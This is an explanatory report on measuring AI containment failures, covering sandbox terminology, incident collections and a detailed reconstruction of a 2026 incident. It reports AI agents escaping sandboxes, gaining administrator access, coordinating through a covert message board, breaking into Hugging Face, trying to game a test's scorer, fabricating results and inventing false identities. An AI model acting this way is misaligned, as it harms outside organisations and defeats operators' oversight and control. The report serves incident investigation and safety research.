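# Measuring AI containment failures: the logs, traces and sandbox records that researchers need

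## What is a containment failure?

A containment failure occurs when an AI agent's actions affect something outside the boundary its operator intended. The operator may be the company that built the agent, a laboratory that tests it or a business that uses it. The thing affected may be another company's server, a public website or a stranger's inbox. Several organisations disclosed such failures in the summer of 2026. The press tends to call them all escapes, a word that covers at least four different things. Distinguishing them requires a few terms, and an ordinary software task can illustrate nearly all of these terms.

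### A coding agent and its sandbox

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in one of its programs. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists browsers, coding environments and even bank accounts among the tools an agent may have. The company's agent can edit files and run commands.

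A model by itself only produces text. The harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software that turns that text into action. It sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, reads the model's output, carries out any command it finds there (a tool call) and returns the result. This repeats until the agent reports that the task is done or reaches a limit on time or money. A run is one agent's attempt at one task. A large developer launches thousands of runs, and the number of runs is one possible denominator for a failure rate.

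The company runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the agent can reach, to keep them off machines that hold sensitive data such as payroll records. The sandbox is often a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer with its own files and network connection. For most repairs, the agent needs to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in online registries. The company therefore puts a filter on the connection that allows traffic to one registry and blocks the rest of the web. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and a rule that permits only named destinations is called an allowlist.

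Even a rule this simple is easy to get wrong. Robinson (2026), who runs ComplexDiscovery, a publication on cybersecurity and legal technology, describes a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in which an allowlist for package maintenance blocked most of the web but not GitHub, a site where many programmers keep their code. The answers to the test were on GitHub.

Every run leaves records, including a transcript, which is the ordered record of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. The reasoning, which is the text a model writes before it acts or answers, is called chain of thought. A transcript covers only what passed through the harness. Networks, servers and identity systems keep infrastructure logs independently of the transcript, and these can list connections that never came back to the harness as text. A configuration record is a dated description of the sandbox during the run, including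 which allowlist was in force and whether the filter was on.

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that blocks or flags dangerous requests and outputs. Testers often remove it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, switches these classifiers off to measure a model's full capabilities, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains. Removing the classifier doesn't change the model's own training. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers but with their safety training in place, so a model tested with "safeguards off" may still refuse some requests.

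### What counts as an effect, and whose intention

The definition depends on whether the agent had an effect outside its boundary, regardless of the agent's aims. Investigators can confirm a login from a log on another company's server, but they can't establish the model's aims as easily from any log. If the definition required knowing those aims, no incident could be counted until the hardest part of its investigation was finished. The definition also excludes some other bad events. If an agent deletes the project it was supposed to repair, that is an accident inside its boundary. If a criminal directs an agent to rob a bank, that is misuse, because the agent is acting within its operator's intentions.

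Cases in which an agent only reads or copies outside data are hard to classify. Kimi K3 copied a public repository and, as far as the published account goes, changed nothing on GitHub. Robinson holds that this was not an escape and classifies it under benchmark integrity and egress control. Judged by its outside effect, it is closest to a near miss, because the agent found a gap in the boundary but nobody outside was worse off. Copying a private customer database is different, because the owner loses control of the data even if the original is intact. Where to draw the line between these two cases is a judgement, and anyone who publishes a count should state where they drew it.

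The boundary in question is the one the operator intended, which may differ from the one it built. Otherwise a sandbox built without restrictions could never fail. OpenAI (2026) applied a similar standard in a 4 August notice about tests by outside firms, which described model activity that went beyond "intended testing boundaries". This definition requires someone to establish what the operator intended, and operators do not always write that down. AISI, for example, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It did not specifically tell them to leave the rest of the internet alone or to refrain from social engineering (deceiving people to get them to do something), because the need for such instructions had not been clear with earlier models. One agent invented false identities, and hardly anyone would argue that AISI wanted that. But when a boundary is mostly unwritten,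 people may disagree about whether less flagrant acts crossed it.

### Four cases behind the word "escape"

The table shows four ways a run of the coding agent could go wrong if the company never wanted the agent to publish anything.

| Case | What happened at the boundary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken boundary | A working control stood in the way and the agent defeated it | The agent gets past the network filter and publishes a package |
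| Missing boundary | The operator believed a control was in place, but through misconfiguration it was not | Nobody switched the filter on, and the agent publishes a package over an open connection |
| Exceeded authorisation | The operator granted the access on purpose and the agent used it for something else | The filter allows contact with the registry for installing packages, and the agent publishes one |
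| Near miss | An attempt failed, or a gap in the boundary had no outside effect | The agent tries to publish a package and the filter blocks the upload |

A broken boundary, a missing boundary or exceeded authorisation leads to a containment failure once something outside changes. A near miss is, by definition, not a containment failure. Robinson sorts the 2026 disclosures along similar lines, but he uses "containment" only for broken boundaries and calls the other two configuration and authorisation failures.

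A rough way to tell a missing boundary from a broken one is to ask whether a plain request for a web page would have gone through. If so, the boundary was missing, whatever the agent did next. The boundary was broken if the agent first had to overcome something. Some events fall in between, such as when the operator knew of a flaw in the filter but had not yet fixed it.

Missing boundaries and exceeded authorisation are harder to tell apart, because the only difference may be what the operator intended, which network traffic alone doesn't reveal. Agents in both AISI's and Anthropic's tests had live internet access. AISI had allowed this deliberately, so it is firm that no model escaped its sandbox. Anthropic believed its agents had no access.

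Newspaper readers had little chance of noticing any of this. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had "escaped containment three times". Later in the article, Jake Moore of the security firm ESET called the matter "a clear design fault". Moore's description fits a missing boundary, while "escaped" suggests that there was a boundary for the agent to get past.

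### Incidents and hazards in the OECD's terms

Governments already have a pair of terms for AI events that go wrong, and they divide the ground differently. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out for the OECD, the intergovernmental body for economic cooperation. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

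- injury or other harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. Its definition otherwise covers the same kind of event and the same list of harms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions for its common report form.

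Several of the OECD's clarifications apply to agents in sandboxes. Harm during a system's development counts, so a test that goes wrong is within scope. Financial and reputational harm to an organisation counts as harm to property, so a break-in can qualify even if the only harm is financial. Perset and Aranda explicitly class near misses as hazards. They also count elements of a system's design and operating context as hazards, so a sandbox with its filter off can be a hazard before any agent has tried to connect.

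The OECD terms classify events by harm, while the four cases classify them by what happened at the boundary. A broken boundary, a missing boundary or exceeded authorisation is an incident if harm followed, and a hazard if harm was plausible but did not occur. A near miss is also a hazard if harm was plausible, so a blocked attempt to look up the weather probably would not qualify. In its own case, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, some with limited external effects, and found no resulting real-world harm. On those findings, the event was a containment failure and an AI hazard, but not an AI incident.

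A tally of AI incidents would therefore leave out some containment failures and would not show what caused the ones it included. Perset and colleagues acknowledge the gap on causes and suggest that further guidelines may be useful where policymakers want such information from parties with privileged access. The OECD's running tally is narrower still because it draws on news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models identify incidents and hazards in the coverage, and when articles about the same event are classified differently, the event gets the most common classification. The OECD accepts that this method probably captures only a subset of events. That subset will almost never include a blocked upload inside a company's sandbox.

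### One effect, three repairs

The package registry's staff would see a package that nobody at the company meant to publish, along with an account name, an upload time and a network address. These details could be identical whether the agent broke the filter, found it switched off or used the access it had.

The company's next step depends on which of these happened. If the agent broke a working filter, engineers need to fix the flaw and probably add a second barrier behind it, and somebody should find out why the agent attacked the filter. If the filter was off, the design may have been sound. The remedy is to check the settings before each batch of runs, since retraining the model would leave the connection open for the next model. If the agent exceeded its authorisation, making the filter harder to break would not help, because the filter allowed the traffic. Narrower access (permission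 to download from the registry but not to upload), clearer instructions and live supervision would help. AISI drew roughly this lesson from its own case. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and will require testers to justify internet access each time.

Misclassifying a containment failure can lead to the wrong fix. Robinson cites a client alert by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which found three distinct kinds of failure in the accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI and warned that treating them as one could lead organisations to choose the wrong corrective measures. Ezell and colleagues make a related argument about agent incidents in general. In their example, an agent follows malicious text on a web page and sends a user's private data to a third party. Better screening of the agent's inputs would help, as would keeping the agent away from such pages, and different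 parties may be able to do each.

An investigator needs several records to identify the case. The configuration record can establish whether the filter was on, and infrastructure logs can show the route the traffic took. To find out what the operator had allowed, the investigator has to check the prompt and any agreement between the developer and an outside tester. The transcript contains what the agent attempted and may include some sign of what it believed was permitted. Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for any of these records because, as Ezell and colleagues note, they depend on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought.

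Sometimes the records will point to faults in both the sandbox and the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that circumvented the controls isolating them from the internet and also acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, so both the sandbox and the model need work. Anthropic judged its own events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", using "harness" loosely for the whole test set-up, but granted that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Both judgements may well be right, but each comes from the company whose models were involved, and an outsider without the records cannot check how much of the fault lay with the model and how much with the set-up.

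Until July 2026, what counts as a containment failure was a question for specialists. Then, in less than three weeks by Robinson's count, public disclosures implicated models from four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi) in unauthorised or out-of-scope activity during cybersecurity tests, and AISI reported a case from its own laboratory. The accounts used different formats and units. Anthropic counted incidents and the runs behind them, while AISI counted individual actions. Outside reviewers got some access, but Anthropic promised the public only one lightly redacted transcript and temporarily withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had reached.

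## What does the public record show so far?

Researchers, companies and public bodies keep at least six public collections of cases in which AI systems did something that their users or operators did not want. None is devoted to containment failures. The broadest covers AI harm of every kind and had reached incident number 1470 by the end of April 2026, while the narrowest held five reports in mid-October. Their compilers started with different questions, so they looked for different things in different places.

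### Two collections built from the news

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between the start of February and the end of April 2026, though not all of them took place in those months. MIT's *Incident timeline* uses a language model to classify every entry by cause, type of risk, severity and risk level under the EU's AI Act. According to the timeline, around half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voice or images. Fraud and targeted manipulation make up a growing share. These are mostly cases of misuse. None of the labels covers the state of a sandbox, and faked videos don't involve one.

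The OECD's monitor also starts from the news. The OECD explains that a platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same story, so an entry corresponds to a news story and not necessarily to an event. For example, the OECD's August 2026 entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) combines events at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI. Another entry from that month, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), is about a statistic, another organisation's count of more than 300 incidents in July.

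These entries are also a poor guide to causes. According to the AI-generated summary of the August entry on the four developers, all of their models escaped "controlled testing environments", but in Anthropic's case a boundary was missing.

News coverage also leaves out most of what a containment researcher would want. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that news coverage favours events that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful, and that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter a database. The point is hard to dispute, although the paper makes it in support of its own method.

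### Screenshots posted on X

Three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched users' posts on X for incidents of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also looked for "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. The Centre runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI.

Their software first collected posts that mentioned AI, used a word for scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It found 3,391,950 of these between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model then discarded 94.6% of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining 183,420, including any text in the screenshots, and scored each out of 9 for evidence of scheming. Only 895 scored 5 or more. After merging duplicates and dropping experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

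That total depends heavily on the cut-off, which is a score of 5. A 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and an innocent explanation must be less plausible. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor, or the post's credibility open to some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would leave 182 and a cut-off of 7 would leave 30. To check the scoring, two human experts and several models rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus. That is respectable, but it leaves room for many one-point differences, and scoring one point lower would exclude most of these incidents.

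The posts have an advantage over news reports because they usually include part of the transcript, but they often lack the context. In the highest-scoring case, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later shared its system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), which contained no instruction to do anything like this. A screenshot alone would not have shown whether the owner had asked for the attack.

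By late August the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Software developers posted most of them. In one of the milder cases, a personal agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. The Observatory believes its figures are too low, because an incident is counted only if somebody notices it, recognises it as significant and posts about it on X. Its published method also excludes tests and experiments, so the laboratory incidents of summer 2026 are mostly outside its scope.

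### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to material that the other compilers did not. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR states that the report's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

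METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps "clearly against the user's intention". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the cases came from public documents such as system cards (developers' reports about new models), incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent showed some degree of both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions sandbox escapes, privilege escalation (gaining permissions the agent was not given), fabricated results and attempts to cover tracks.

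A fabricated result can qualify for this list even if nothing left the sandbox. METR's standard can also exclude a containment failure if the agent did not know it was overstepping. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, according to the Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. If the model thought the business was part of the exercise, it did not knowingly overstep, so the incident might not meet METR's standard despite the harm to the business.

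METR wanted to know whether agents would attempt harmful actions at all, which doesn't require a representative sample. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The 44 cases cannot be turned into a rate because they come from public reports, private reports and METR's own tests, which have no common total of runs to divide by. The two scores also do not identify a cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

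### Agent traces on public websites

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, searches public websites for traces left by agents, which can reveal activity that no developer has reported. Its *Incident Investigations* contained five reports as of 14 October 2026, three of them by volunteers. The only stated criterion for inclusion is that an instance be "notable". One report covers agents that used public web services to analyse a music recording for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark. One of their workflows split its code across 42 web addresses. Another report describes attempts by models from several companies to get round website restrictions during benchmark runs, but does not establish that any succeeded.

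Two of the five entries are marked "model and operator unknown". Without knowing who the operator was, nobody can establish what boundary they intended. One of these entries describes an agent that searched historical newspapers through an unusual route, and somebody may have asked it to do exactly that.

Developers sometimes supply information missing from the public record. In September 2026, Transluce reported that what appeared to be OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI then confirmed activity at that site and at those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, none of which amounted to a breach, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*. The public traces had suggested that the agents were OpenAI's, but it took the company's confirmation to establish this.

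### Manifold Security's ledger

Manifold Security sells protection against misbehaving agents. Its product maps the servers, databases and tools that a customer's agents connect to and alerts security staff when the agents behave unusually, as Hoodline's *San Diego Upstart Races to Rein In Rogue AI After Meta Meltdown* (2026) describes. Manifold also keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. That criterion is closer to the definition of a containment failure than any of the others, although it also covers damage that agents do without crossing a boundary.

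IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main figures from Manifold's ledger as of 30 October 2026. The ledger held 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026, ranging from sandbox escapes to supply-chain compromises (attacks through software on which others rely). The root cause was fully public in 24% of them (about 14), and the exact model and version were public in 12% (about seven). Manifold also judged that companies had not fully revealed 92% of the "core details" of an agent's set-up, which include its system prompt and reasoning settings. Manifold benefits commercially if readers find these numbers alarming. The numbers may still be right, but they depend on Manifold's judgement of what counts as full disclosure, and a stricter standard would lower the share counted as fully disclosed.

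The ledger's median delay between an agent's first action and public disclosure was 70 days. The true delay is probably longer, because the October ledger includes recent incidents only if they were disclosed quickly. For example, it could not include an August 2026 incident that the developer announces in 2027. It also omits incidents that nobody ever discloses.

### The laboratories' own tally

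On 26 September 2026, the news site Axios published a number far larger than any of these. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The sources described models that bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites, set up message boards or tried to get past monitors.

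The same sources said the figure includes unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, and that some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, they said, but they expected that the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands. OpenAI has said that its own review of its models' actions during training and evaluation will take months.

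If the sources are right, the six collections contain a very small share of the episodes the laboratories have on file. The exact share depends on how many of those episodes would have qualified for any of the collections, which is unclear from Axios's description.

### Why the totals cannot be compared

| Collection | Count | What one unit is | Who usually has to notice it first |
|---|---|---|---|
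| AI Incident Database | Up to number 1470 by April 2026 | A harm of any kind involving AI | A journalist |
| OECD monitor | Updated continuously | A group of articles on one news story | A journalist |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Over 1,600 in 2026 by late August | A set of posts on X about one incident | A user who posts a screenshot |
| METR | 44 | An agent's act clearly against the user's intention | A developer or METR's own testers |
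| Transluce | 5 | A report on one or more agents' activity | A researcher or volunteer who studies public traces |
| Manifold Security | 59 | A publicly reported harmful action that the operator did not intend | Whoever makes the incident public |
| Laboratories' tally, per Axios | "Tens of thousands" | A step that outside evaluators would consider problematic | The developer or a security researcher |

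In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack would be counted differently under these units. The OECD's monitor groups it in one entry with events at three other developers. The Observatory's method would exclude it because it happened during a test. Manifold's ledger would presumably count it as one of 59 incidents. A laboratory that counted by run could reach several hundred from this attack alone.

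Thresholds for counting an incident differ just as much. In November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. A tally that includes failed attempts, like the one Axios described, could include this case, but a list of harmful actions probably would not.

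The lists also overlap. The Observatory's July figure became an entry in the OECD's monitor, and METR and Manifold both draw on public reports, so adding the totals would count some events twice. Statisticians can sometimes use this overlap to estimate how many cases are missing from every list, but only if the lists count the same kind of thing.

### What the record can support

The public record shows that containment failures happen. Much of the best evidence comes from organisations' admissions about their own models or tests, which they had little reason to invent. The record also includes at least one published example of each main type: a broken boundary in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a missing boundary in Anthropic's tests and exceeded authorisation in AISI's. It doesn't show how common each type is. Even within Manifold's ledger, about three-quarters of the incidents lack a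 full public explanation, and the remaining quarter may be the ones that were easiest to explain.

The incident counts can't be converted into rates because they have no matching denominators. According to Mills, Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The published description is consistent with 10,000 incidents in 900,000 runs, or about 1%, and with 90,000 in 200,000, or 45%. The incidents also include some from outside testing, and a single run can produce several. Mills does cite one proper rate from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic designed those tasks to be unsolvable without escaping, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary work.

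The Observatory's series is the closest thing to a trend in the public record. In the data Shaffer Shane and colleagues analysed, monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction by 1.3. Growing discussion of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but growing use of agents might. OpenClaw, a free framework for running a personal agent, went viral early in 2026. If five times as many people were running agents by March, incidents could have risen fivefold without any agent becoming less reliable.

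The rate of reported AI loss-of-control incidents reached a record this summer, but it was only about 8% above the previous peak. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience put it at 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with 10.5 at the March peak. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that July's count of more than 300 was almost double June's, but most of the rise since June was a return to the spring level. Mills reports that some at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, while other executives and researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour. The Observatory's series can't be used to settle this disagreement because it leaves out laboratory tests.

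Comparisons between developers are also unreliable. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts would be a fair basis for ranking the models only if both had similar tasks and a similar number of chances to take such actions. Even then, one run with unusually many actions could account for most of a model's total. Comparisons across the public collections are less reliable still, because a developer's count also depends on how thoroughly it searched its own logs and how many of its findings it chose to publish.

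## What did investigators learn from the logs of the Hugging Face incident?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented containment failure. Hugging Face and OpenAI each reconstructed it from their own records, and OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. The accounts agree on most of what the agents did, but not on why.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with its safeguard classifiers off, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The sandboxes could connect to Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages, and the agents used that server to reach the internet and one another.

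### From the first signals to disclosure

The technical report that OpenAI published in August traces the events back to the spring. The main dates, in UTC, are these:

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs left requests for a missing file on the package server, and others found them | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
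| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package server | Around this time an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked the package server out | A second alert led responders to find that agents had gained administrator access, and OpenAI took the server offline |
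| 7–8 July | Evaluations resumed on a rebuilt server, and agents reached the internet and started a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production workers (units that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
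| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym that day |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The first episodes were unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training could not reach the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to get onto the internet and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own.

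By the end of June, OpenAI's responders had linked the alert of 27 June to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. Yet when OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or how much the messages between agents mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. More logging would not have helped much, because the records already contained the warning.

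OpenAI discovered its part in the attack while investigating the 19 July alert about its own systems. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. At first, nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. The two companies shared their findings on 20 July, and OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were probably behind the intrusion.

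### Three sets of records

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruding agents' actions from its own records. A victim's records are good evidence of which accounts the agents used, what they reached and when they lost access. They don't include the agents' instructions or reasoning, or anything the agents did before the intrusion.

OpenAI had by far the widest range of records, including security alerts, server and identity logs, files preserved from the package server, transcripts and the training history of the models involved. Its event table goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the server. OpenAI also searched the chains of thought from past training runs. In one run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often as training went on, and some of this behaviour earned them reward. This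 is important evidence about the causes of the incident, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

The outside researchers had a narrower set of records but learned more from it about the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws on about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The team couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure itself, but it could ask for more data and received it several times.

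The times match well where the records overlap. OpenAI's table shows that one agent found Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July and another first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 the next day. METR puts these events at around 9:40 and 16:00. The match is encouraging, but the accounts are not fully independent, because METR took some technical details of the attack from timelines the two companies had already released.

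OpenAI's and METR's numbers sometimes differ. OpenAI reported that the agent found 14 valid credentials on 10 July, while METR reported that it found two working ones. Neither report mentions the discrepancy. OpenAI and METR may have counted different things, such as every credential in a leaked file versus only those the agent tried first, but the published accounts don't give enough detail to tell.

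### Six days on site

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them on contract. They took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free credits to run its models. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
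- How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
- Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the last.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never intended to release. The other 5% or so ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the instructions, an agent had to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it took another approach.

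The other questions depended on how complete the data was. On the first visit, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, the researchers started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and the full set of board entries, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This kind of search finds agents that were visibly attacking but can miss those that helped prepare the attack or passed on information. In their first report, the researchers said they could not draw confident conclusions.

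They tested this worry on their second visit, on 5 and 6 August. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the 15 had an author in the roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found authors for six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for some misses, OpenAI estimated that the selected transcripts, which had looked most relevant, contained roughly 30% of the attack activity.

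For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained a text string associated with the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier set. Of these, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

With fuller data, the researchers could follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it, and they corrected some of their mistakes. For example, "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was usually the name of an agent that handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The researchers had previously taken the word for a stage in a joint project.

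### Checking the coverage and the clock

The researchers then repeated their coverage test on the new data. They had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others it found only the likely author, mostly because the transcript ended early or had lost a section when the agent's environment reset. One message had no author in the data. METR concluded that its agents were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that it had records of slightly over 90% of that activity.

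Those readings are reasonable, but the sample is small. At 95% confidence, one miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of messages having authors outside the data, and 93 exact matches are consistent with about 86% to 97% of messages being traceable to a recorded action. The test also covered only the main board, although agents communicated elsewhere too. An agent that took part in the attack without using the main board could be missing from both the sample and the transcripts.

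The order of events was harder to establish because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that reconstructing those times was not feasible with the time and computing power available. So the researchers looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example because it had asked its computer for the date, and assigned evenly spaced times to the steps in between.

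The researchers tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, so the researchers also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, the times in the transcripts were right to within seconds. The estimated times for the other ten were right to within a few minutes.

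### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The timing bears on the agents' motive, which OpenAI and METR explain differently. OpenAI describes the attack as a familiar kind of cheating, in which the agents looked online for solutions to their tasks and tried to take them from Hugging Face. METR found that most of the agents were instead seeking information about how the test's automated scorer worked. The two reports came out on the same day. OpenAI had drawn on METR's findings but kept its own explanation, while METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

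The order of events supports METR's account. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, two days before they broke into Hugging Face. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way, so much of their work on the board went into making a flag look legitimate. Some agents thought that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, might show how the scorer made its decision. Others hoped that Hugging Face hosted part of the scoring system.

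As METR understands it, OpenAI never ran that check. The agents could have handed in the flags they already had and passed.

METR also had an AI agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' recorded attempts, so most were interested in both. Asked to pick one main motive for each, the AI agent chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or recorded attempts for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail and considers the two motives hard to separate in many cases. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful. The evidence therefore supports treating answer theft as a secondary motive.

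Hugging Face could hardly have discovered the agent's purpose from its own logs, because an agent looking for the answers may download the same private dataset as one trying to understand the scorer.

### What else the transcripts showed

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments and had meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The count of 1.2 million entries is much higher because agents split files into pieces, and nearly seven in eight entries were file fragments.

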